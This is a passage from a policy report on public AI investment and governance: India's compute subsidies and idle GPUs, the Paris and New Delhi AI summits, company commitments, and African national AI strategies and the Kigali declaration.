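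In November 2026 the technology ministry presented three more models. The Tribune's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B and 5B* reports that EKA-1 supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, plus programming languages, and can run offline on computers. The two smaller Dhīr models handle English and ten Indian languages and run on a mobile phone. A health worker in a village without reliable internet could use such a model, and anyone can adapt it because its developer released the weights under a permissive licence.

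By December 2025, the mission's shared library, AIKosh, had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, an average of two or three per user. By July 2026 it had grown to more than 14,000 datasets and 331 models. These figures don't measure how well the models work or whether the 20 applications have improved a public service.

### Chips without enough users

Most of the subsidised chips seem to be idle. Of the 33,099 chips that suppliers had committed, the mission had assigned 12,638 to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures are second-hand, as the website veda.ng repeats them from the *Economic Times*, which took them from an official letter to suppliers. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (October 2026) also calls India's domestic compute "severely underutilized", and a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake".

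More than 20,000 chips had no assigned user, which could reflect slow approvals, strict eligibility rules or a lack of applicants. Faster approvals might put some of those chips to use, but they wouldn't help with another 5,220 that were assigned but idle.

Rhodium Group attributes this mostly to weak demand, according to Financial Express. Big Indian technology firms deploy AI for foreign clients and prefer global cloud companies. Few start-ups train their own models, and most AI products Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. Indian AI start-ups also raised only $1.3 billion last year, 0.6% of the global total. A lower price per GPU hour doesn't solve any of these problems, because companies that don't train models don't need H100s.

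Business Standard reports that the government will probably respond by encouraging suppliers to sell chip time abroad at commercial rates. The government also plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of time on them in advance, then pass it on to Indian users as they apply.

This second change moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer. Running 10,000 chips continuously for five years would take 438 million chip-hours. At the earlier average price of 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's entire compute budget. New bids may be lower, and fees would recover some of the cost if people use the chips.

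### Money promised and money released

The mission has also spent much less than its headline budget. It spent 0.19 billion rupees in the financial year 2024–25. The government cut the following year's allocation from 20 billion to 8 billion and allocated 10 billion for 2026–27, according to Financial Express and PRS Legislative Research. Even if the mission spends both allocations in full, it will have used about 18% of its budget in three of its five years.

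By February 2026 the agency running the mission had received only 4 billion rupees (about $42 million), or 3.9% of the total of 103.7 billion. ThePrint reports that a parliamentary committee blamed the ministry for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money at the start of the year. Slow spending is better than paying for chips that nobody uses, but it makes the total a poor measure of what India has done so far.

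### Three hours of American investment

Spread evenly over five years, the budget is 20.7 billion rupees a year, or about $218 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, they would invest India's annual amount in less than three hours.

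| IndiaAI Mission | Rupees | Dollars | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average year of the full budget | 20.7 billion | $218 million | 0.03% |
| Allocation for 2026–27 | 10 billion | $105 million | 0.015% |
| Actual spending in 2024–25 | 0.19 billion | $2 million | 0.0003% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The American figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, while the Indian one leaves out what private suppliers pay for their chips. The first round of bids alone included 12,896 H100s. Outlook Respawn puts the price of each at $25,000 or more, so together they would cost more than $320 million, several times what the government had released by February. But even ten times the mission's budget would be only 0.3% of the American total.

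A small budget can pay for useful models. Six months' use of Sarvam's 4,096 chips reportedly cost 2.47 billion rupees (about $26 million), of which the government covered 40%. The mission's budget for foundation models would cover eight such bills. It could also support university researchers, or adapt existing open-weight models to Indian languages and to jobs such as explaining a benefit application to someone who can't read the form.

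India's five-year AI budget is too small to pay for a frontier model. Financial Express cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft alone had spent more than $100 billion on its partnership with OpenAI by May 2026, including infrastructure. India's budget is about 1% of that. Rhodium Group says that Indian attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls", and that Chinese models are an attractive alternative to build on.

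### Switzerland and Paris

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model that anyone can download and copy, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages. They also published the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models keep secret, so outsiders can check what went into it.

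The research initiative behind Apertus had a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU hours on a public supercomputer. The grant is modest for a rich country, although it leaves out the cost of the supercomputer. Apertus was not a frontier model at release, and its developers did not intend it to be one. The advantage of spending public money on something people can copy is that a public laboratory in Nairobi could download Apertus without asking Switzerland for computing time.

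Current AI, a fund launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, spreads the cost across borders. Governments, foundations and companies, including Google, pledged an initial $400 million for public-interest AI, such as open datasets and tools. The founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year. The four American companies would invest that much in about six hours. Pledges can also take a long time to turn into spending. Even India, with a finance ministry and a single national programme, released less than 4% of the programme's money in nearly two years, so a fund that depends on many donors could easily be slower.

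### Can poorer countries afford this?

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that many governments already have high public debt and that the full cost of AI industrial policy is "often poorly measured". It recommends improving governance and helping businesses use AI productively.

The cost of India's support for data centres is poorly measured. Rhodium Group describes a 20-year tax holiday, on top of state concessions on land and power. None of this appears in the IndiaAI budget, and the lost tax could eventually matter more than the chip subsidy. The data centres will mainly serve foreign customers, and Rhodium Group doubts they can create the jobs that states expect in return.

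India can afford the full mission, which in an average year would take 0.04% of the central government's spending of around 50 trillion rupees. But a country with five million people would have fewer taxpayers to share the cost of a data centre and fewer researchers to use it. CSIS proposes regional computing centres, which it says could cut costs by as much as half compared with separate national ones. Member countries would have to agree on who gets the chips first, but they would be less likely to leave most of them idle. The Global Fund for AI that UN advisers proposed could help pay for regional centres.

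The Center for Global Development's advice also fits the Indian evidence. If India is limited by demand, spending on digital records and trained staff in hospitals would probably achieve more than buying another 10,000 GPUs. This objection applies less to public models and datasets, because they make AI easier to adopt and because a country that can't afford to make its own can use another country's.

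### Independence on imported chips

The IndiaAI Mission uses foreign chips, although Indian ministers often present it as a route to technological independence. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* includes an official statement that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The developer of Dhīr trained its "indigenous" models on Google's chips in Google's cloud.

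Brookings replies that almost no country can control every layer of AI and that most should aim for "managed interdependence". Under this approach, a government identifies where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and adopts standards that let it switch between them. India has done some of this by accepting bids for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and others. The protection is limited because Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies, and one decision in Washington could affect all three.

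Foreign governments and companies can cut off some parts of the system more easily than others. An export ban would stop India from buying new chips, but those already in Mumbai would keep working, and nobody can take back a model that Indian universities have downloaded. A hospital that uses a foreign company's model over the internet could lose access overnight.

A subsidy created to help Indian start-ups could also weaken American export controls if idle chip time is sold abroad. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers, who can't get enough advanced chips, to be keen to rent India's for as long as those controls leave gaps for remote use. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk rely on the controls to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

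### Surveillance and prestige

Public ownership doesn't guarantee that the public benefits. A government that supplies identity, payments and AI could combine records from all three to track people or decide who looks suspicious. As of March 2026, government bodies run 41% of the mission's approved projects. That share makes rules for the government's own use of AI especially important, though it isn't evidence of surveillance, since a project might predict crop disease.

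India's safeguards are mixed. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare payments but stopped private companies from demanding it. The 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies. veda.ng repeats a complaint that the ministry hasn't published its method for removing personal details from the datasets it shares.

Defenders of public AI can reply that private cloud companies collect data too, and that people can vote out a government. Models that run offline offer better protection, because a clinic can keep patients' records on its own computer. A government could also publish what its agencies use the shared chips for, with narrow exceptions for security.

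Prestige is harder to separate from usefulness. Ministers can make the news by announcing 45,000 GPUs, but not by announcing a cleaner set of speech recordings in a minority language. veda.ng notes that the success of UPI and Aadhaar was measured by completed transactions, while that of the AI mission is mostly measured by chips and money. If ministers had to announce how many hours the chips were used and how many people they served, they would have more reason to find users for the chips they have before ordering others.

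A national model can be worthwhile even if pride was part of the motive. Its engineers learn skills they can use elsewhere, and taxpayers may get a return. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government could take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. Such a stake would be worth $15–30 million on paper, against a reported subsidy of about $10 million. But owning part of one company gives the government a reason to favour it over its competitors.

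### Open weights and public testing

Public models are good value because anyone can download them, but this also makes them hard to control. If a company finds that customers are misusing a model on its own servers, it can close their accounts or change the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

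For the public models released so far, this is probably a good trade. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would have little reason to choose an Indian-language model small enough to run on a phone when companies have released much more capable open-weight models. The relevant risk is the danger a model adds to what is already available, and a weak model adds very little. Public models also bring the most benefit in languages that companies have neglected.

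Publishing the weights of public models becomes a worse trade as the models approach the frontier. If a government releases a model and later finds that its tests missed an ability to help design a pathogen, it can't undo the release. It could test each model first and publish the weights only if they add little to what people can already download. Otherwise it could keep the model on public servers and give approved researchers access. That would lose some of the benefit of letting people copy the model, and the government would have to pay for computing each time someone used it.

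Public compute can also support safety testing. Independent researchers need chips to run an open-weight model thousands of times and try to break its safeguards, and they may not want to ask the model's developer for them. One per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's compute budget would buy about 3.3 million H100 hours at 140 rupees an hour, enough to keep more than 370 of these chips running for a year.

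While most of India's chips are idle, safety testing wouldn't take chip time from a start-up or a hospital. Staffing is a tighter limit than chips, because the mission's budget for safe and trusted AI is about $2 million over five years. That has to cover every subject from bias to privacy, and it wouldn't pay for many experienced evaluators. Even with more GPUs, evaluators would also need permission from OpenAI or Google to test a closed model properly.

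## The New Delhi summit and the development agenda

India also took its ideas about sharing AI to other governments through the AI summits. It co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025 and hosted the next, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. By then the main subject of the summits, which began at Bletchley Park, had changed from frontier risk to development.

### Paris changes the subject

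The Paris summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it. The signatories called for action on inequality and help for developing countries to build AI capacity, and they still described their approach as rights-based. The summit also launched Current AI, the fund for public-interest AI.

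Before the summit opened, some experts called a draft of its statement a "wasted opportunity". Transformer's *Leaked* published the draft, which was dated 30 January and barely mentioned AI risks.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government thought it was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that governments should pay more attention to AI's opportunities and that Europe's rules could hold back innovation.

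Both governments then renamed their AI safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the summit, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both institutes still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so part of the frontier-risk agenda continues as national security work.

### Seven pillars

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven short sections, which the Indian hosts called pillars or "chakras". Each names at least one initiative.

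| Pillar | Initiative | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to computing, data and other basic resources | Take note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that others can copy | Take note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise its development |
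| Science | A network of research institutions | Take note of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Take note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Take note of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise the principles, take note of the playbook |

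In diplomatic language, to "take note of" a document is to acknowledge it without necessarily approving of it. The signatories do this once in each of six of the seven pillars. In fewer than 1,000 words, the text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times.

The firmest promise is that the signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They committed no money, set no deadline and made nobody responsible for the results. The first pillar recognises the importance of affordable access, but nobody has promised to provide, for example, cheaper computing power to a university in Senegal.

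Development got much the same treatment at Bletchley, where it was a side issue, but that treatment is more surprising at New Delhi, where development was the main topic. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a $3 billion worldwide AI fund in his opening speech, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). The declaration does not mention a fund.

Some of the initiatives could still be useful. If one country's agriculture ministry has built a good advice service for smallholders, the Global AI Impact Commons could save another ministry from starting from scratch. Sharing projects this way costs little, but somebody has to keep the collection up to date and check that the projects worked.

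### What the signatories left out

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley summit declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The ministry's text confirms the last figure, as it does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk".

The signatories came closest to addressing catastrophic risk in the pillar on secure and trusted AI, where they noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". The Safe and Trusted AI working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of material for testing AI systems in the Global South. The declaration instead has a Trusted AI Commons, which looks like the same project renamed.

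Word counts are a crude measure. A government can treat AI help with designing a pathogen as a security problem, and the tools in the Trusted AI Commons might test for it. But the signatories didn't name any dangers, so an official who wants money for such tests will find little support in the declaration.

The New Delhi signatories focused on development and dropped both catastrophic risk and the everyday harms that critics of Bletchley cared about. Their declaration does not contain the words "rights", "privacy", "bias" or "fairness", all of which are in the Bletchley Declaration.

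This counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim. If talk of catastrophe had kept these harms off the agenda, they should have received more attention when governments stopped talking about catastrophe. Instead, both subjects disappeared. Perhaps adoption and investment displaced them, or perhaps the hosts avoided anything that might put off the American government.

The declaration also gives little support to the labour framing. In the human capital pillar, the signatories supported AI literacy, vocational training and reskilling. The text contains the word "workforce" twice but never "worker", "job" or "employment". A call-centre agent in Manila might therefore get a training course, but the declaration gives her no claim to be notified before software replaces her, and it offers nothing to data labellers in Nairobi.

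The New Delhi Declaration also doesn't address who owns AI resources, though its signatories supported wider access to them. Someone who holds the public-infrastructure or economic-system framing would consider ownership the main question. Nolan (2026) points out in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that a handful of countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise needed for frontier models. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

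### Who signed

The number of endorsers depends on the date and on what the count includes. On 21 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, reported 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus these two organisations, and seem to have counted the organisations twice.

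The table compares this list with the original Bletchley signatories, using the UN's statistical regions. (These put Cyprus and Türkiye in Asia.)

| Region | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | Share of the region's UN members that endorsed New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 35 | 81% |
| Asia | 11 | 25 | 53% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 13 | 39% |
| Africa | 3 | 12 | 22% |
| Oceania | 1 | 3 | 21% |
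| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Total | 28 | 90 | 47% |

The New Delhi summit aimed to give the Global South a bigger role. Its list has 64 countries that were not on the original Bletchley one, and more of them are in Europe than in any other region. However, 21 of the 64 belong to the European Union, which had already joined the Bletchley Declaration as a bloc. Of the other 43, 35 are in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean.

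That is a real gain in breadth, though smaller than the increase from 28 to 90 suggests. Africa is still poorly represented. Neither South Africa nor Nigeria is on the list, though Nigeria agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

### Why did so many countries sign?

Singh and colleagues take the long list as evidence that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad support for them. India clearly won broad support, but it is less clear that the development framing was the reason.

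The number of signatures mostly reflects how many countries attended. At Bletchley, every country represented signed the declaration. More than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi, and 90 endorsed that summit's declaration.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 also shows that the number of countries supporting a declaration may have little to do with its framing. Seoul's main declaration mentioned safety almost as often as Bletchley's. But it came from a small session of leaders, and only ten countries and the European Union supported it, almost two thirds fewer countries than at Bletchley.

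More governments may have gone to New Delhi than to Bletchley simply because India invited more of them. Brookings contrasts the closed event at Bletchley with a summit that admitted 300,000 people (other estimates go up to 600,000), but admitting the public is different from inviting governments. Comparing the two invitation lists would help to settle this. India was willing to accept latecomers, since the list of countries grew from 86 to 90 after the summit had closed.

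India's diplomacy probably helped as well. Prime Minister Narendra Modi held at least seven meetings with foreign leaders during the summit, including those of Bhutan, Croatia, Greece, Mauritius, Spain and Sri Lanka, according to The Asia Group. All six countries endorsed the declaration, as did Bangladesh, the Maldives, Myanmar and Nepal, which are close to India and had not been at Bletchley. Pakistan did not endorse it. Good relations with India would explain this pattern at least as well as enthusiasm for the text.

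On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. The summit declaration came out the next day with American support. The timing doesn't prove that the two countries traded one for the other.

The best-supported explanation is that the declaration's obligations are weak. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, told the New Delhi summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, but it still endorsed the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain, because a vague sentence about "security aspects" does little to address the complaint that the Paris statement was too weak on national security.

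The charter in the first pillar offers a rough test of this explanation. It covers access to computing, data and open models, which are central to the development agenda. All 92 endorsers of the declaration took note of the charter, but Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself.

The host and the framing were the same in both cases, and even the charter is voluntary. Some governments may have needed more time to study it. Still, many were apparently willing to support development in general but not to endorse a more specific document about it.

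Countries could also endorse the declaration without having helped to write it. On 10 February, EU officials circulated a revised draft to member states, published as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft matches the final text almost word for word, with a blank for the endorsing countries' names. Some governments had presumably commented on earlier versions, but the text was nearly finished more than a week before leaders met in New Delhi and approved it.

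The framing may still have affected attendance. A government with no AI developers of its own has an obvious reason to send a minister to a summit about farming, health and education, and less reason to send one to a discussion of model testing. But the list of signatures doesn't show how many governments came for that reason.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February, a group of AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. There are two, and both are voluntary. The Asia Group names 11 signatories:

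- six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- Cohere, from Canada;
- four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

Singh and colleagues put the total at 13.

Under the first commitment, the companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The deadline is the next summit, in June 2027. Anthropic had been publishing research on how people use its Claude models since early 2025, so a new report from the company would not necessarily result from the commitment.

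Usage data can show what work people ask chatbots to help with, but on its own it can't show how that affects jobs. Suppose people in Kenya ask for help with bookkeeping twice as often as a year earlier. Bookkeepers may be working faster, or small firms may have stopped hiring them. A researcher would need payroll or employment records to tell which, and the companies haven't promised to share those.

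The second commitment is to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who work for civil society and academic organisations, call this commitment "an essential first step" in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They say it took years of research and advocacy to get this far.

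Testing AI models in different languages is hard to do well. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of test questions. Companies often translate tests from English, and the translations can miss what local users need to know. A translated medical test might contain little about tuberculosis, for example, because the disease is far less common in much of the West than in India.

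Bhatia and colleagues propose involving local experts and future users, publishing detailed results and letting independent researchers test the models without facing legal threats. At the summit, Anthropic announced evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, which fits the aim of testing models in local settings. But if a company picks its own partners, outsiders still depend on that company for access.

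This commitment could also help with severe risks, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English may not refuse in a language its developer has hardly tested. But the companies promised to make models more reliable across languages, and they can decide whether to test refusals too.

Neither New Delhi commitment resembles the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, but he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

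### What supporters and critics make of it

Supporters of the summit have a good case that its subject was overdue. Brookings says much of the world wants to benefit from AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. A health chatbot that doesn't work in the local language is already a problem for a clinic with no doctor. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the emphasis on health, farming, education and livelihoods "a useful corrective" to a narrow focus on existential risk or corporate competition.

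Safety research also had a place outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and 15 research institutions, including some from India, Africa and Latin America, launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to work on safety for developing countries. This was more safety work than the declaration implies, and it suggests that researchers in the Global South see safety as their concern too.

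Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) makes a different criticism of the summit. Amnesty wants binding rules, including bans on technologies incompatible with human rights. It points to the Indian state of Telangana, where it found that an automated system had excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support.

Telangana is a difficult case for the argument that AI governance should put development first, because a minister could present an automated welfare system as a success for AI adoption when it processes more claims at a lower cost, even if families who qualify for food aid go without. To find out whether such a system helps poor people, someone has to check whom it turned away and give them a way to appeal. The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration encouraged the spread of AI in public services without asking for these checks or appeals.

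WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, makes a similar point more sympathetically in *Trust in What We See* (2026), written for the opening of the summit. It welcomes the shift towards affordable AI and wider access to computing, but argues that a development framing is incomplete without human rights.

Amnesty also says engagement with civil society was "woefully absent". Taken literally, this goes too far, since WITNESS planned to take part and Bhatia and colleagues describe a meeting their organisations held at the summit. The complaint is stronger if it is about civil society's influence, because JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that a coalition of digital rights groups said the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency and independent oversight.

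DFRLab adds that worker organisations were not strongly represented. Unions had made the same complaint about Bletchley, so shifting the focus from frontier risk to development did not give them a real say.

The lack of binding rules is a weaker criticism of New Delhi in particular. DFRLab points out that the earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding standards either, and concentrated on practical results such as the British safety institute. By that standard, New Delhi should get credit for whatever its commons, networks and company data achieve, but it's too early to know how much.

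Investment was the most visible result. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology in India over two years. The largest pledges run much longer, with $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Group by 2035. Spread evenly, they would provide a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South by 2030 was an existing plan.

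Most of this money is for data centres and related infrastructure in India. It may well help India, but it does little for Bangladesh or Tanzania, whose governments endorsed the same declaration. If the goal of development is access for poorer countries in general, investment in the host country is a poor measure of the summit's success.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government's two priorities for the summit are to use AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

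The word "safe" has therefore returned without displacing development. The Swiss have not said whether it covers catastrophic risk, and they say the plan leaves room for new developments. Labour is not one of the priorities, although skills and jobs could come up under "prosperity".

Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is helping to shape the summit as Switzerland's delegate. Before the summit opens, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations with governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Unions and rights groups will have an early chance to comment, which matters if the declaration is again nearly finished before delegates arrive.

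The summit will be modest, with a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the organisers will not allow sponsors to have undue influence. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that, to save money, heads of state and government will not meet. The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN conference on practical uses of AI, so officials from poorer countries could attend both on one trip.

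According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, says Geneva will build on New Delhi and the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues expect the new emphasis on development to be "difficult to walk back". That may be right, but each host so far has changed the theme, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

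## African AI strategies and the place of safety in them

Only 12 African countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Ten months earlier, 52 had signed an African declaration in Kigali, Rwanda. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were the only African members of the UN that did not sign it. African governments have also been writing national AI strategies, which are a better guide to their priorities than a text that India circulated. The strategies all treat AI as a route to development. They vary widely in how much they cover safety, and very little of their safety content concerns frontier models.

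### Scoring the strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, compared two sets of documents. One is a collection of 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI from ten African governments and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. The other consists of national strategies and policy frameworks, plus the African Union's continental strategy. (The introduction counts twelve countries in this second set, but the method section and the results table have thirteen.)

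They read each document in full and scored it by hand because they thought the texts were too few and too varied for software to sort reliably. They judged the strategies on their tone, their emphasis on development, their attention to safety and how much detail they gave about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. Nigeria's links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, for example, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. The safety scores varied much more:

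| Safety score | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The African Union's strategy scored medium to high.

The score covers ethics, governance and risk management of every kind, so a high score doesn't mean that a government is worried about catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan mostly found discussion of "proximate" risks such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They found little about "structural" risks, by which they mean the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Morocco went furthest in discussing the risks of advanced AI.

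The line between proximate and structural risks is blurry. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms and "data colonialism", which Iluobe and Selvan count as proximate risks, although both sound like concentrations of power. Their finding that African governments neglect structural risks therefore depends partly on how they sorted the examples. Their narrower finding that these governments rarely discuss frontier models is more secure.

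Nine countries appear in both sets of documents. Four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) scored lower on safety in their public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. Ethiopia fell furthest, from medium-high to low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "Our slumber worries me more than AI", and he is now the African Union's champion for AI and digital health, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. Perhaps officials drafting a strategy feel they have to cover every subject, while a leader speaking to investors can leave out difficult ones.

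The sample is small, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some statements because of language and translation problems. They explain what each score covers but not what separates a medium score from a high one, so another reader might have scored the same texts differently. They also warn that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can soon deliver. Their measure of detail doesn't help much with this problem, because they rate every strategy except Mauritania's "substantive".

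Most African countries have no AI strategy. At least 17 of the African Union's 55 members have a strategy or a draft, including those that Okolo and Raji listed in July 2025.

### Nigeria, Kenya and the African Union

Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. Nigeria's parliament has been less thorough. Four AI bills, which the House of Representatives has combined, passed their second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji point out that the main bill on AI use requires risk assessment but, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't divide systems into levels of risk. The bill would therefore give a regulator little guidance on whether to check a spam filter less strictly than software that controls a power station.

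Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 would set up a professional society and license people to work with these technologies. Critics say it is too narrow and lacks effective means of enforcement.

Ministers have more to report on infrastructure. At a conference in Abuja in November 2026, Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, described a planned 90,000-kilometre fibre network, a programme to train three million technical workers and a government-backed language model. iAfrica's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* reports that he said these investments, with the national strategy, had put Nigeria first in Africa for responsible AI governance. Trained staff would help a regulator with safety checks, such as testing hospital software, but a fibre network would not.

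The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls AI "a strategic asset" for achieving Agenda 2063, the union's long-term development plan. Its Executive Council endorsed the strategy in July 2024 as guidance, so it doesn't bind member states. Okolo and Raji describe its four classes of risk:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water;
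- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection;
- structural risks, including unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity.

"Structural" means something different here than it does in Iluobe and Selvan. None of the four classes covers catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but most cover things an African regulator could act on. Kenya, for example, can measure how much water a data centre uses, but it has no authority over how OpenAI trains a model in the United States. The strategy's first phase ends in 2026 and a review is due in 2027, according to iAfrica's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, so governments will soon have a chance to add to the list.

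### The Kigali declaration

The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025, reproduced by AI Expo Africa), signed in Kigali, begins by acknowledging the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, but most of it is about building an African AI industry. The signatories promised stronger PhD programmes, open datasets, computing centres in every region and an "Africa-first" approach to procurement. They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel, which would study risks as well as opportunities.

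The declaration combines the development and public-infrastructure framings. It calls in general terms for safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy and rights, but doesn't mention frontier models, catastrophe or workers.

Katusiime reports in *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund* that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda acknowledged the uncertainty about privacy and safety but saw no alternative to using AI. He wanted Africa to start by building a strong foundation for connectivity.

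### What became of the $60 billion

The declaration's most ambitious promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. BusinessDay puts that sum at 2.2% of the continent's annual output of $2.78 trillion. The signatories named no contributors and set no deadline. In January 2026, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* reported that the fund "remains largely on paper".

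Several smaller schemes have appeared since Kigali, none of them clearly part of the promised fund. The closest to a successor is a proposal from the Africa AI Council, which the Kigali signatories had endorsed. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy, formally established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* reports that the council has proposed a $2.5 billion "AI Fund for Africa", though the parts it lists add up to only $1 billion. Even $2.5 billion would be about 4% of the promised $60 billion, and less than a quarter of the $10.5 billion listed in the proposal as Africa's need for data centres and their power supply.

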